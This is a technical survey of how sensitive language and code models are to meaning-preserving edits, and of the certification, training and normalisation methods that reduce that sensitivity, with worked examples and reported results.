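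Tag sequences also differ from parse trees. "Critics watched the film with subtitles" and "critics watched the film with friends" have the same tag sequence but different trees. Conversely, adding an adjective to "the film" changes the tag sequence but barely changes the tree. Shaib and colleagues' results therefore concern the order of word classes, and a model could be sensitive to that order without representing phrases.

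### Equations inside coding prompts

Like a program, a formula has a definite parse tree, and we can say exactly when two formulas are equivalent. But models often receive formulas in English requests. In *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) rewrite the formula in such a request, leave the English unchanged, and check the program the model writes.

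One prompt asks for a C program that takes `b` and finds every `b`-digit number `x` for which `x = a^b`, where `a` is a natural number. GPT-4o correctly calculated `x` as `a^b`. When the researchers added `b` to both sides, giving `x + b = a^b + b`, GPT-4o wrote a program that calculated `x` as `a^b + b`. It had apparently copied the right-hand side without accounting for the extra `b` on the left.

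The edit follows a simple rule, in which each E stands for any expression and I for a number or coefficient:

```
E1 = E2     becomes     E1 + I = E2 + I
```

Sarker and colleagues define 18 kinds of edit for equations and 12 for expressions without an equals sign. Even these need side conditions. For example, multiplying both sides by `I` gives an equivalent equation only if `I` isn't zero, because `0 · x = 0 · y` is true for any `x` and `y`. Their rules exclude the number 0, but a coefficient such as `a` may be an input that the user sets to 0. At least one of their prompts includes the condition that no input is 0.

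They call their measure the syntactic robustness degree. For a given prompt, it is

```
rewritten formulas for which the generated program is correct
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                all rewritten formulas tested
```

A program counts as correct if it behaves like a reference solution, so a model gets no credit for being consistently wrong. The measure averages over the formulas tested, so it can be much higher than robust accuracy.

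Sarker and colleagues wrote or collected 52 prompts. For each formula, they produced up to 20 versions at each number of edits from one to five, which gave about 4,000 rewritten prompts. They ran each prompt five times, compiled the resulting C programs and compared their output with the reference on 100 random inputs, allowing for rounding. They also reviewed 100 programs manually and found none that had passed by mistake.

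### Reasoning and translation

Whether the rewriting matters depends on how the program must use the formula. Sarker and colleagues give two prompts with the same formula for the attraction between two bodies, `F = 9.8 * a * b / d^2`. In the first, the program has to calculate the force from `a`, `b` and `d`. They call this a translation prompt because the model only has to turn the formula into C. In the second, a reasoning prompt, the program has to calculate the work needed to move one body from distance `c` to distance `e`, so the model has to integrate the formula and get `9.8 * a * b * (1/c − 1/e)`.

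Across four models and several ways of prompting, the average syntactic robustness degree was 83.80% for translation prompts and 42.86% for reasoning prompts. These scores were about 8% and 30% lower, respectively, than those for the original formulas.

The models could have had the smaller loss on translation prompts without recognising the formulas as equivalent. If an edit adds 5 to an expression and then subtracts it, a program that copies the longer expression still gives the right result. Reasoning prompts often require the model to rearrange the formula, which the added terms make harder.

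The models did worse with each additional edit. GPT-3.5 lost an average of 9.52% per edit, while GPT-4o lost 3.45% when the prompt told it to work step by step. The two Llama models also failed for reasons unrelated to the formulas, such as answering in Python or ignoring the program's inputs, which lowered their scores on both original and rewritten prompts.

### Simplifying the formula first

Because the edits follow known rules, a program can undo many of them before the model receives the prompt. Sarker and colleagues wrote nine simplification rules for equations and seven for expressions. For an equation, the simplifier first moves everything to one side, then cancels redundant terms and factors until no rule applies. It would simplify the example above like this:

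```
x + b = a^b + b
x + b − a^b − b = 0      move everything to one side
x − a^b = 0              cancel + b and − b
```

With simplification, the average syntactic robustness degree rose from 54.05% to 74.42%. Each model improved by between 10.63 and 37.55 points, and the scores came close to those for the original formulas. GPT-4o did 2.73 points better with the simplified formulas than with the originals. Some other models did slightly worse, perhaps because the simplifier doesn't always restore the original form. In this example, it leaves `x − a^b = 0`, where the original gave `x` directly.

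The test suits this defence unusually well, since the simplification rules largely reverse the researchers' edits. The rules would probably help less with formulas that differ in other ways, such as `(x + 1)^2` and `x^2 + 2x + 1`. But simplification takes little compute, works with any model and doesn't change a formula's meaning if the rules are sound. English sentences have no agreed simplest form, so no comparable defence exists for them.

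Stronger models may not need it. Sarker and colleagues also tested o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on reasoning prompts using five of the edits that had harmed GPT-3.5 most. Its score fell by only 1.95%.

### Equivalent formulas can be harder

A rewritten formula can have the same answer and still take more work to solve. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025), in *ASyMOB*, started with 100 university-level problems, such as integrals and limits, and inserted expressions that equal 1. For example, they might multiply a term by `sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax)`. The percentages of correct answers for some of the models were:

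| Solver | Original problems | With expressions equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, running code | 76 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 39.2 |
| o4-mini, without code | 95 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without code | 95 | 84.7 |
| SymPy | 100 | 21.9 |

The symbolic mathematics library SymPy scored perfectly on the original problems, as expected, because Shalyt and colleagues had used computer algebra to check the problems they selected. Its fall to 21.9% shows that the insertions made the problems harder even for a system that works entirely on expression trees and doesn't learn from training data. The language models could simplify each inserted expression in isolation, so their lower scores reflect the difficulty of long calculations as well as any dependence on familiar forms.

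Some much smaller changes also lowered the success rate. In one set of variants, the researchers inserted only the number 1, for instance as a factor. This made some expressions just 3% to 4% longer, yet in some cases the success rate fell by half or more, which the extra work can hardly explain.

DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much less accuracy than the older models, and all three are now well behind the best available. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Wan and Zhai (2025) tested 18 models on advanced competition problems. The models lost much more accuracy when the problem changed but the plan of the proof stayed the same than when only variable names changed, and this gap didn't close for the strongest models. Changing the problem goes beyond a tree edit, however, because it can alter the answer.

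## Proving that no edit in the class changes the answer

When a perturbation class is too large to check member by member, a proof has to handle many members at once. One way is to calculate with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers.

### Interval bound propagation

A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, then repeatedly adds them, multiplies them by weights and applies simple functions. Interval bound propagation does the same calculations on ranges. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single number per word. If "movie" is 0.10 and "film" is 0.15, the interval [0.10, 0.15] covers both. The main rules are:

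```
[l, u] + [l', u'] = [l + l', u + u']
w · [l, u]        = [w·l, w·u]  if w ≥ 0,  or [w·u, w·l]  if w < 0
g([l, u])         = [g(l), g(u)]  if g never decreases
```

Applying these rules layer by layer gives a range for each of the network's output scores. If the bottom of the correct label's range is above the top of every other label's range, no input in the starting range can change the answer. The method is sound because the range at each step contains every value that the real calculation could produce.

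The output interval usually also contains values that no edit produces. Suppose a network represents "movie" as (0, 1) and "film" as (1, 0), then adds the two numbers. The sum is 1 for both words. But the input intervals include only the fact that each number lies between 0 and 1, so the interval for the sum is 0 to 2. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same answer for both words, yet this can't be proved from the intervals because 0 to 2 includes values on both sides of the threshold.

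### How ARC reuses and merges calculations

Zhang and colleagues certified their film-review classifiers with ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification). In its basic form, ARC works on LSTMs, which process a text one word at a time and summarise the words so far in a list of numbers called a state. "To the movie" and "to the film" have the same state after "to the", so ARC calculates that state only once.

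ARC also merges states. It groups the possible beginnings of a sentence by how many of the original words they cover, which edits they have used and their current length. Suppose a rule may delete one minor word from "to the movie". After two original words and one deletion, the text so far is either "to" or "the". ARC replaces the states for these two texts with the smallest interval that contains both, then processes the next word once for the whole group. If that word has synonyms, an interval covers those as well.

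Merging reduces computation but loses precision. The intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12] merge into [1, 12], which includes values such as 5 that neither contains.

After the last word, ARC combines the results for every permitted use of the budget and checks the worst case. Zhang and colleagues prove that the final interval contains the state of every member of the class. With n rules and a budget δ for each, the number of LSTM steps is

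```
O(length · n · ∏δ)
```

where ∏δ is the product of the budgets. For two deletions and two synonyms, the work grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the number of versions can grow with the fourth power of the length.

### From strings to trees

A Tree-LSTM computes each node's state from the states of its two children. ARC therefore groups the versions of each subtree by the edits applied to them. With up to two deletions and two synonyms, there are 36 ways to apply the edits and divide them between a node's children. Trees therefore require more computation than strings, O(size · (∏δ)²), where size is the number of nodes.

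Each of the three leaf edits has a simple effect on the states:

- **Replacing a word:** the leaf's interval covers the permitted synonyms.
- **Duplicating a word:** the leaf becomes a node whose two children both have the leaf's original state.
- **Deleting a word:** the parent takes the state of the remaining child. If a whole subtree consists of minor words, ARC can delete all of it, provided the budget allows that many deletions.

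A small example shows how this works. Each leaf has a single number, and each inner node computes 0.5 · left + right:

```
root
├── inner node
│   ├── the      0.20
│   └── movie    0.10   (or film, 0.15)
└── great        0.60
```

The permitted edits are deleting "the" and changing "movie" to "film", which gives four versions:

| Version | Inner node | Root |
|---|---|---|
| the movie great | 0.20 | 0.700 |
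| the film great | 0.25 | 0.725 |
| movie great | 0.10 | 0.650 |
| film great | 0.15 | 0.675 |

With intervals, we can cover all four at once:

```
movie or film         [0.10, 0.15]
inner, "the" kept     0.5 · 0.20 + [0.10, 0.15] = [0.20, 0.25]
inner, "the" deleted  [0.10, 0.15]
inner, merged         [0.10, 0.25]
root                  0.5 · [0.10, 0.25] + 0.60 = [0.65, 0.725]
```

If a score above 0.5 means a positive review, every version is classified as positive. The merged interval at the inner node includes values that no version produces, such as 0.18, but they don't change the conclusion here. ARC would keep versions with different numbers of edits separate until the root, but the final interval would be the same in this case. A hundred synonyms for "movie" would require no more steps at the nodes above it.

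Zhang and colleagues give equations only for these three leaf edits. The same approach could cover swapping the operands of `a + b` in a network that processes syntax trees, because the `+` node would combine the same two states in the opposite order.

Renaming is harder because all occurrences of a variable must change together. Letting each occurrence vary independently would still be sound, because the larger set includes all consistent renamings. But `a` occurs three times in the example function `f`, so with 1,000 possible names, the proof would have to cover a billion combinations instead of a thousand. The intervals would also be very wide. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that if any character may replace any other, the intervals cover every text of the same length and verification becomes impossible.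 A long list of permitted names could have nearly the same effect.

### What ARC proved about film reviews

Zhang and colleagues took their parsed, five-grade film reviews from a collection called the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. ARC training adds the worst loss within the final interval to the ordinary training loss, which encourages the network to keep its intervals narrow. The table sets the earlier results for deletion and synonyms beside those for two other pairs of edits. Figures are percentages of the test set, and each kind of edit had a budget of two:

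| Permitted edits | Training | Accuracy | Certified | Robust, by checking every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and synonyms | Normal | 50.3 | 4.1 | 33.8 |
| Deletion and synonyms | ARC | 46.4 | 30.9 | 41.9 |
| Duplication and synonyms | Normal | 50.3 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Duplication and synonyms | ARC | 46.1 | 17.1 | 37.6 |
| Deletion and duplication | Normal | 50.3 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Deletion and duplication | ARC | 46.5 | 19.2 | 40.0 |

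For all three pairs, ARC training made the networks both more robust and easier to certify, but lowered accuracy by about four points. A more robust network isn't always easier to certify, though. Training on damaging examples found by a search raised robust accuracy for deletion and synonyms from 33.8% to 38.4%, but lowered the certified share to 1.6%.

With ARC training, the gap between certified and robust reviews was smaller for a plain LSTM that only classified reviews as positive or negative. Under deletion and synonym substitution, ARC certified 72.5% of reviews, and 77.0% were robust. The smaller gap may be partly due to having fewer grades, since a smaller change in the scores can move a review between neighbouring grades than from negative to positive.

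In a test with up to three synonyms, ARC took an average of 0.17 seconds per review, while POPQORN, an older verification tool, took 12.7 minutes. For a normally trained network, POPQORN certified 28% of reviews and ARC certified 5%. For a network trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC certified 67%.

### Randomised smoothing

Interval methods need a network's weights and work poorly unless its training has kept the intervals narrow. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's answers. It runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to that answer, not to the original model's answer on a single input.

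The noise can consist of hiding words at random, as *RobustMask* (2025) does to defend models that rank search results. If an attacker has changed only a few words and the defence hides enough words, the changed words are unlikely to all remain visible.

Suppose a program has 20 names. Each noisy copy keeps one of them, chosen at random, and replaces the others with placeholders. If an attacker renames r names, a copy can differ from the corresponding copy of the original only if it keeps one of those r names. The share of copies that the model gets right can therefore fall by at most r/20. If the model was right on 80% of copies, it is still right on at least 55% after five renamings, so the majority vote cannot change. Six renamings could reduce the share to 50%, which is no longer a majority.

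In practice, we have to estimate the 80% from a sample. If the model is right on all of 100 random copies, we can be 99.9% confident that it is right on at least 93.3% of all possible copies. The certificate is therefore statistical, and there is a small chance that it is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with SAFER, a smoothing method for synonyms, on a set of longer film reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each method certified for up to two substitutions:

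| Training | ARC | SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| With randomly edited reviews | 0.1 | 89.7 |
| With ARC | 79.6 | 86.7 |

SAFER did well with either network, but it needs thousands of noisy copies per review, and its guarantees are only statistical.

More noise gives larger certificates but usually lowers accuracy. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, an earlier method that hides words, on short news stories. With 40% of the words hidden, RanMASK had an accuracy of 96.2% and a median certified radius of one word, meaning more than half the stories were certified against one changed word. With 90% hidden, accuracy fell to 91.1% and the median radius rose to five words.

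### Does ENBECOME's proof cover renaming?

In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to code with ENBECOME, which they describe as the first system to provide certified robustness for neural code models. ENBECOME makes 100 noisy copies of a program, changing about 90% of the names in each, and takes a vote among the model's predictions for those copies.

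For CodeBERT on defect detection, this defense reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. According to the paper, an attacker who changes no more identifiers than a program's certified radius cannot change the vote. The reported radius averages 1.63 identifiers for defect detection, where programs average 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 for clone detection, where they average 8.20.

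However, the proof assumes a different kind of noise from ENBECOME's. In the proof, masking a name removes it completely, as in the example with 20 names. If the noise masks every name the attacker changed, the noisy copies of the original and attacked programs are identical, so the model must give the same answer for both. ENBECOME instead inserts, replaces or deletes random characters. If an attacker renames `buffer` to `queue`, a copy of the original might contain `bufer` and a copy of the attacked program might contain `quexe`. These copies still differ, so the model's answers may differ where the proof requires them to match. The theorem therefore doesn't cover wholesale renaming with ENBECOME's noise, and the radius of 1.63 is not a proven guarantee.

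Han and colleagues note that enough character edits can turn any name into any other, but the proof depends on how similar the noisy copies are. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) explain in *RS-Del* that the noise need not imitate the attack, as long as similar inputs produce statistically similar noisy copies. Replacing the selected names with placeholders would meet this requirement and cover any renaming. The radii would have to be measured again, because the model might be right on fewer of the copies.

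A separate problem is that the radius formula assumes the model is no more likely than usual to be right on copies that show a changed name. In the example with 20 names, the formula would limit the loss from seven renamings to 0.8 · 7/20, or 28 points, leaving 52% of the vote and certifying the answer. But the model was right when shown any of 16 names, and an attacker could rename seven of those. The model might then be right for only nine names, or 45%, and lose the vote. RanMASK's certificates use the same approximation. Han and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether a radius of r covers r changed identifiers or only fewer than r, which matters when the average radius is 1.63.

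The theorem does not cover structural edits, because it requires the two programs to differ only in their identifiers. ENBECOME still reduced the success rate of CODA, an attack that also changes structure, from 44.39% to 11.70% on defect detection. But this is an empirical result for one attack, and a search aimed at the smoothed model might succeed more often.

Smoothing could in principle cover structural edits too. Suppose the noise turned `f` into one of its eight structures at random and drew new names for both parameters from a fixed list. Every version of `f` would then produce the same copies with the same probabilities, and so the same expected vote. This requires the permitted edits to be reversible, and it is useful only if the model does well on code rewritten this heavily.

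### Certificates for string edit distance

Other certificates cover every text within a certain edit distance of the original. RS-Del does this for sequences such as the bytes of a file. Its noise deletes each byte with probability p. If an attacker replaces r bytes, the chance that the noise deletes all of them is p^r, and what remains is then the same as for the original file. The share of correct answers can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. With two possible labels and a share μ of correct answers on the original, the certificate holds as long as

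```
μ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2
```

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit applies when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes. If p is 0.995 and the model is right on every noisy copy, r can be as large as 138. On one malware dataset, a detector given only about one byte in 200 was 96.5% accurate, compared with 98.9% without smoothing.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) developed CERT-ED from RS-Del. CERT-ED deletes words and works with more than two labels. LipsLev, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses no random noise. It calculates a limit G on how much one character edit can change the correct label's lead over another label. Dividing the lead by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the answer. For example, if the lead is 2.5 and G is 1, no two character edits can change the answer.

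| Method | Unit | Model tested | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del | Bytes | Malware detector | 91% of files correct and certified at distance 128 |
| CERT-ED | Words | RoBERTa, a transformer | Median distance of 2 to 8, depending on the dataset |
| LipsLev | Characters | Network with one convolutional layer | 38.80% of news stories at distance 1, and 13.93% at distance 2 |

LipsLev needs only one run of the network, which takes about a hundredth of a second. Checking every possible single edit took 29 seconds per story and showed that the network was robust on 62.07% of the stories, so LipsLev failed to prove robustness for many stories where it holds. The network classified 74.80% of unedited stories correctly.

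One renaming can exceed these distances. Changing `a` to `x` throughout `f` takes three character edits, more than the two in the LipsLev results above. Changing `a` to `total` takes twelve. CERT-ED counts words, but its deletion rate sets a limit that no model can exceed:

| Words deleted | Largest possible certified distance |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |

With 90% deletion, CERT-ED cannot certify the renaming of a variable that occurs seven times as a separate word, even if the model is right on every noisy copy. RS-Del certifies much larger distances, partly because executable files are long. Its median certified distance of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file. At the same deletion rate, a function of 1,000 characters would be left with about five.

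These certificates also cover edits that ought to change the answer, such as replacing `>` with `<` in `f`. In an English example from Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper, "he likes cat" is one word away from both "he loves cat" and "he hates cat". If the correct label differs between two of these sentences, a certificate at distance one proves that the model is wrong on at least one of them.

Counting larger units solves part of the problem. RS-Del can treat a whole machine instruction as one element. Treating source-code statements the same way would make inserting a print statement count as one edit, but renaming a variable would still change every statement that uses it. Huang and colleagues also cite work on guarantees against inserting and deleting subtrees, which is closer to tree edits, but it concerns PDF malware detectors with fixed-size inputs.

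### Guarantees for most versions

Sampling versions at random gives a weaker guarantee but is easier to do. If a model makes no mistakes on 2,995 independently drawn versions, we can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 0.1% of the distribution.

This works for any model and any set of edits that we can sample from, including structural ones. Mahmud and colleagues' margin of error for coding agents is a guarantee of this kind, since it concerns average success over randomly rewritten repositories. But such a guarantee doesn't rule out rare failures. If all 8,008,008 versions of `f` are equally likely, a failure rate of 0.1% still allows about 8,000 wrong answers, and an attacker needs only one. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that produced the sample, and a different generator might produce the difficult versions much more often.

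Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but it combines them with a proven limit on how much an edit can change the vote, so its certificate covers every version of the input within the radius. The remaining uncertainty is whether the samples gave a good estimate of the vote on the original input.

### What blocks proofs for transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with others in the input. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and bounding such products is difficult. Suppose that q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Two simple upper limits on their product are

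```
q · k ≤ q
q · k ≤ k
```

When q is 0.9 and k is 0.2, the product is 0.18, so the second limit (0.2) is much closer than the first (0.9), but the first is closer when the values are reversed. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares its method, BuFFeT, with an earlier one that always used the first kind of limit. BuFFeT can set a blend of the two for each product and adjust the blends until the proof succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

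Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, including TinyBERT, a small pretrained model. Each proof covered moving one word's vector by up to a distance ε while the rest of the input stayed the same. It therefore covered every replacement word whose vector was within ε of the original's, but not insertions, deletions or reordering. For six-layer models, BuFFeT could certify values of ε up to about 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could.

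A fixed input length is a serious obstacle to proofs about structural edits, because adding a statement adds tokens and shifts all the later ones. An LSTM summarises the tokens processed so far in a state of fixed size, so ARC can merge the states for beginnings of different lengths. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, so the vectors for versions of different lengths don't match up directly.

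Verifying each program sketch separately is a partial solution. `f` has just eight sketches, and only the names vary within each. But a tokenizer may split one name into two tokens and another into four, so programs with the same sketch can still differ in token length. Longer programs also have far too many sketches to check one by one.

LipsLev's approach doesn't transfer easily either, for three reasons given by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. A proof would need to limit how much a character edit can change the tokenizer's output. Transformers that read individual characters avoid the tokenizer but do poorly on some classification tasks. Standard attention has no finite limit on how quickly its output can change with its input, so there is no G to divide the lead by.

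Randomised smoothing avoids these problems because it uses only the model's outputs, and CERT-ED already works with a transformer. But smoothing needs a vote among a fixed set of labels, and a coding agent's correct patches can differ from run to run. The vote could instead be on whether each patch passes the tests, but a certificate would then show only that the agent usually succeeds on noisy copies of the repository, not that any particular patch is correct.

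## Reducing sensitivity through training, normalisation and model design

The searches that find damaging edits can also supply training data. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average loss on programs as people wrote them. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each program that a search can find. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use roughly the second of these two objectives, where w stands for the weights, L for the loss and q for a sequence of k edits:

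```
ordinary      minimise over w:   average over (x, y) of  L(w, x, y)
adversarial   minimise over w:   average over (x, y) of  max over q of L(w, q(x), y)
```

Researchers call the second a min-max objective because training minimises the loss that the attacker maximises. ARC training has the same form but replaces the maximum loss with an upper bound based on intervals.

### Training on program sketches

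Solving the min-max objective exactly would require a full search for every program at every training step, including parsing, editing and conversion each time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid most of this work by generating the program sketches before training starts. They train on single edits from eight rules, so each program has at most eight sketches, or up to 1.2 million for a training set of 150,000 programs. During training, they only search for ways to fill the holes in the sketches.

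They compared this with two simpler methods. One adds a single randomly rewritten copy of each program to the training data. The other uses the sketches but fills the holes at random. The table shows F1 scores on Java and Python functions from GitHub, first on unedited code and then after an attack with one edit and a gradient-chosen name:

| Training | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java | code2seq, Python |
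|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 → 17.2 | 28.9 → 16.2 | 39.2 → 19.6 | 37.4 → 21.0 |
| One random copy added | 32.6 → 21.4 | 29.8 → 20.9 | 39.4 → 19.7 | 36.8 → 20.8 |
| Sketches, random names | 38.1 → 30.1 | 36.6 → 29.8 | 40.0 → 23.5 | 37.6 → 22.5 |
| Sketches, gradient-chosen names | 37.8 → 32.8 | 36.2 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 27.5 | 37.3 → 23.8 |

Training on sketches barely lowered scores on unedited code, and seq2seq's score rose by 5.5 to 7.7 points. Most of seq2seq's gain under attack came from random names, which raised its score by about 13 points. Using gradients to find the worst names added only two or three more. code2seq gained much less, especially on Python.

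Training on single edits also helped against sequences of several edits. When the attack used five edits, the ordinary seq2seq model's F1 score on Java fell from 32.3 to 9.8, while the score of the model trained on gradient-filled sketches fell from 37.8 to 29.7 (or 27.4 with the larger search described earlier). But these attacks used the same eight rules as the training.

### Do the gains carry over to other edits?

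Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested what happens when the rules differ. They fine-tuned six models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and used 11 transformations:

- **Names:** rename all parameters, or rename the function.
- **Structure:** reorder the parameters, move the body into a separate function, insert code that never runs, or define an extra function and call it.
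- **Comments and layout:** insert a comment, delete all comments, add white space, or paste code from the training set as a comment.
- **Random:** apply one of the other ten, chosen at random for each function.

The four changes to comments and layout are surface edits, since they leave the syntax tree unchanged.

Risse and Böhme's first algorithm tests one transformation at a time. It measures how much a model's performance drops on transformed test code after training on the original code, on code with the same transformation, or on code with a different one. The table gives averages over the six models. Devign results are accuracy in percent, and those for VulDeePecker, another collection of vulnerable code, are F1 scores.

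| Training code | Test code | Devign | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.7 | 87.2 |
| Original | Transformed | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Transformed | Same transformation | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Transformed | Different transformation | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training on the same transformation restored an average of 69.0% of the performance each model had lost on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different transformation increased the loss by an average of 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker, though this was only 0.7 and 1.6 points. The percentages are large because some models had lost very little to begin with. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points.

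The experiment was also a harsh version of training on rewritten code, because Risse and Böhme transformed every training function and the models never saw the originals during fine-tuning. Their algorithm doesn't test these models on unedited code either, so the extra loss could mean that the models became more sensitive to other edits, or that they did worse on any code without the edit from their training.

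Training on a mixture of transformations worked better. When each training function had one of nine transformations and the test used the tenth, the models recovered part of the lost performance, though less than when they had trained on the tenth. Some of the benefit may have come from transformations in the mixture that resembled the tested one, such as different ways of adding comments.

A model can also be too insensitive. The second algorithm checks whether a model changes its answer when it should, using about 13,100 vulnerable functions and their patched versions. A model that gave the same answer for both functions in every pair would score 50%. After training on ordinary data, the six models averaged 43.4%, so they got both functions wrong more often than they got both right. Training on such pairs raised the average to only 59.8%. Wrong labels may explain some of the errors. Risse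 and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled as vulnerable and found 23 that were not, plus another nine they could not decide about.

### Learning from equivalent programs

Training can also use pairs of equivalent programs, neither of which needs a label. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining four small models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on Java and Python functions together with rewritten copies. Their six rewriting rules rename all variables, convert loops in either direction, change `x++` to `x += 1` or `x += 1` to `x = x + 1`, and swap the branches of a conditional.

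The models had two training tasks. In the first, they predicted hidden tokens in the original and rewritten functions. The second, called contrastive learning, concerns the vector that a model produces for each program. Training moves vectors for versions of the same function closer together and vectors for different functions further apart. For a program i and another version p of the same function, the loss is

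```
−log [ exp(s(i,p) / 0.1) / sum over all other programs j of exp(s(i,j) / 0.1) ]
```

where s measures how similar two vectors are and the sum covers the other programs in the training batch. Suppose that the batch contains only p and one unrelated program. If s is 0.9 for p and 0.5 for the unrelated program, the loss is about 0.02. If the unrelated program's similarity rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.31.

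To test the models, He and colleagues applied all six rules to each program and measured how well the models retrieved other programs that solve the same problem. The table shows retrieval scores on the original and rewritten programs, where 100 is perfect:

| Model | Java | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 77.3 → 51.2 | 83.7 → 62.2 | 56.2 → 25.6 |
| With invariant pretraining | 82.4 → 59.3 | 85.6 → 70.6 | 57.8 → 31.4 |
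| GraphCodeBERT | 82.2 → 53.5 | 86.1 → 65.9 | 58.8 → 30.3 |
| With invariant pretraining | 84.4 → 62.3 | 86.7 → 73.9 | 59.2 → 33.7 |

The extra pretraining also improved scores on original programs, and the gains extended to C++ even though He and colleagues had rewritten only Java and Python programs. Across four models and four test sets, the median gain on rewritten programs was 8.1 points, which closed only 29.6% of the gap between original and rewritten programs. On a second task, classifying programs by the problem they solve, the median gain was 3.6 points, or 8.7% of the gap. Accuracy on original programs in this task was already close to its limit on most datasets and hardly changed.

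He and colleagues call contrastive learning the main source of the gains. But when they trained CodeBERT without it, the model kept just over half of its average gain on rewritten programs (3.9 of 7.1 points). They did not compare this with further pretraining on unedited code, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training alone.

The test combined the training rules in new ways but used no new rules, and He and colleagues claim robustness only to edits made with those rules. One of the rules can also change what some Python programs do. If `x` is a list, `x += [1]` changes the existing list, while `x = x + [1]` creates a new one, which matters if another variable refers to the old list. A model trained to treat the two as equivalent learns to ignore this difference. He and colleagues expect few such cases in their data but haven't counted them.

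Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, trained a language model to write equivalent programs itself. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a goal:

```
reward = α · (the new program compiles) + β · (it gives the same outputs on the tests)
```

Exact copies earn nothing. In a second stage, the model learns to edit code according to instructions. A comparison model spent the same total number of training steps on the second stage alone. Both started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of editing tasks that each model solved, before and after changes to the code, its layout and its descriptions, and the percentage on which the outcome stayed the same:

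| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| Trained only to edit | 53.7 | 50.9 | 75.0 |
| o4-mini | 57.4 | 53.7 | 83.3 |
| SemRep | 57.4 | 53.7 | 88.9 |

SemRep was more consistent than the comparison model by 13.9 percentage points. The 6.7% gain in robustness in the paper's abstract matches the comparison with o4-mini. But SemRep's accuracy fell by 3.7 points on the changed tasks, the same drop as for o4-mini and the original QwQ-32B. The percentages imply only 108 tasks, so the outcome changed on about 12 tasks for SemRep and 27 for the comparison model. Some of these changes could be chance differences between runs.

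Ordinary accuracy did not fall, although SemRep also had an advantage when solving tasks because it first writes an equivalent version of the code and then edits that version. Adding this step to the comparison model, without any training on equivalent programs, raised its score on the original tasks from 53.7% to 56.5%.

### Giving every version the same form

Normalisation makes equivalent inputs identical before they reach the model. Sarker and colleagues' formula simplifier is one example. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) gives a general method. It groups programs that are linked by a chain of permitted edits, each applied forwards or backwards. The normaliser replaces every program in a group with the same representative, and the model trains and predicts only on these representatives.

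For the example function `f`, the normaliser could apply these rules:

1. Name the parameters `v1` and `v2`, in order.
2. Write `x > y` as `y < x`.
3. If a conditional's test starts with `not`, remove it and swap the branches.
4. Put the operands of `+` in alphabetical order.

All 8,008,008 versions of `f` counted earlier then become:

```python
def f(v1, v2):
    if 0 < v1:
        return v1 + v2
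    else:
        return v2
```

A deterministic model that reads only the normalised form of a program gives the same answer for every version that shares that form. Its robust accuracy across these versions therefore equals its accuracy on normalised programs, regardless of the number of edits, and can be measured without a search.

But this covers only the listed edits. For ordinary numbers, `return b + max(a, 0)` computes the same result as the body of `f`, yet the four rules do not give them the same form. Another rule could handle this case, but others would always remain, because a normaliser that gave two programs the same form exactly when they were equivalent would decide program equivalence, which is impossible in general.

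Normalisation can also remove useful information. Suppose two programmers' test programs differ only in that one writes a certain loop with `for` and the other writes it with `while`, and the first wrote 60% of the programs. A classifier can identify both authors perfectly from the original code, but an attacker can fool it every time by converting the loops. Normalisation makes the programs identical, so the classifier can do no better than always naming the first programmer, which is right 60% of the time, with or without an attack.

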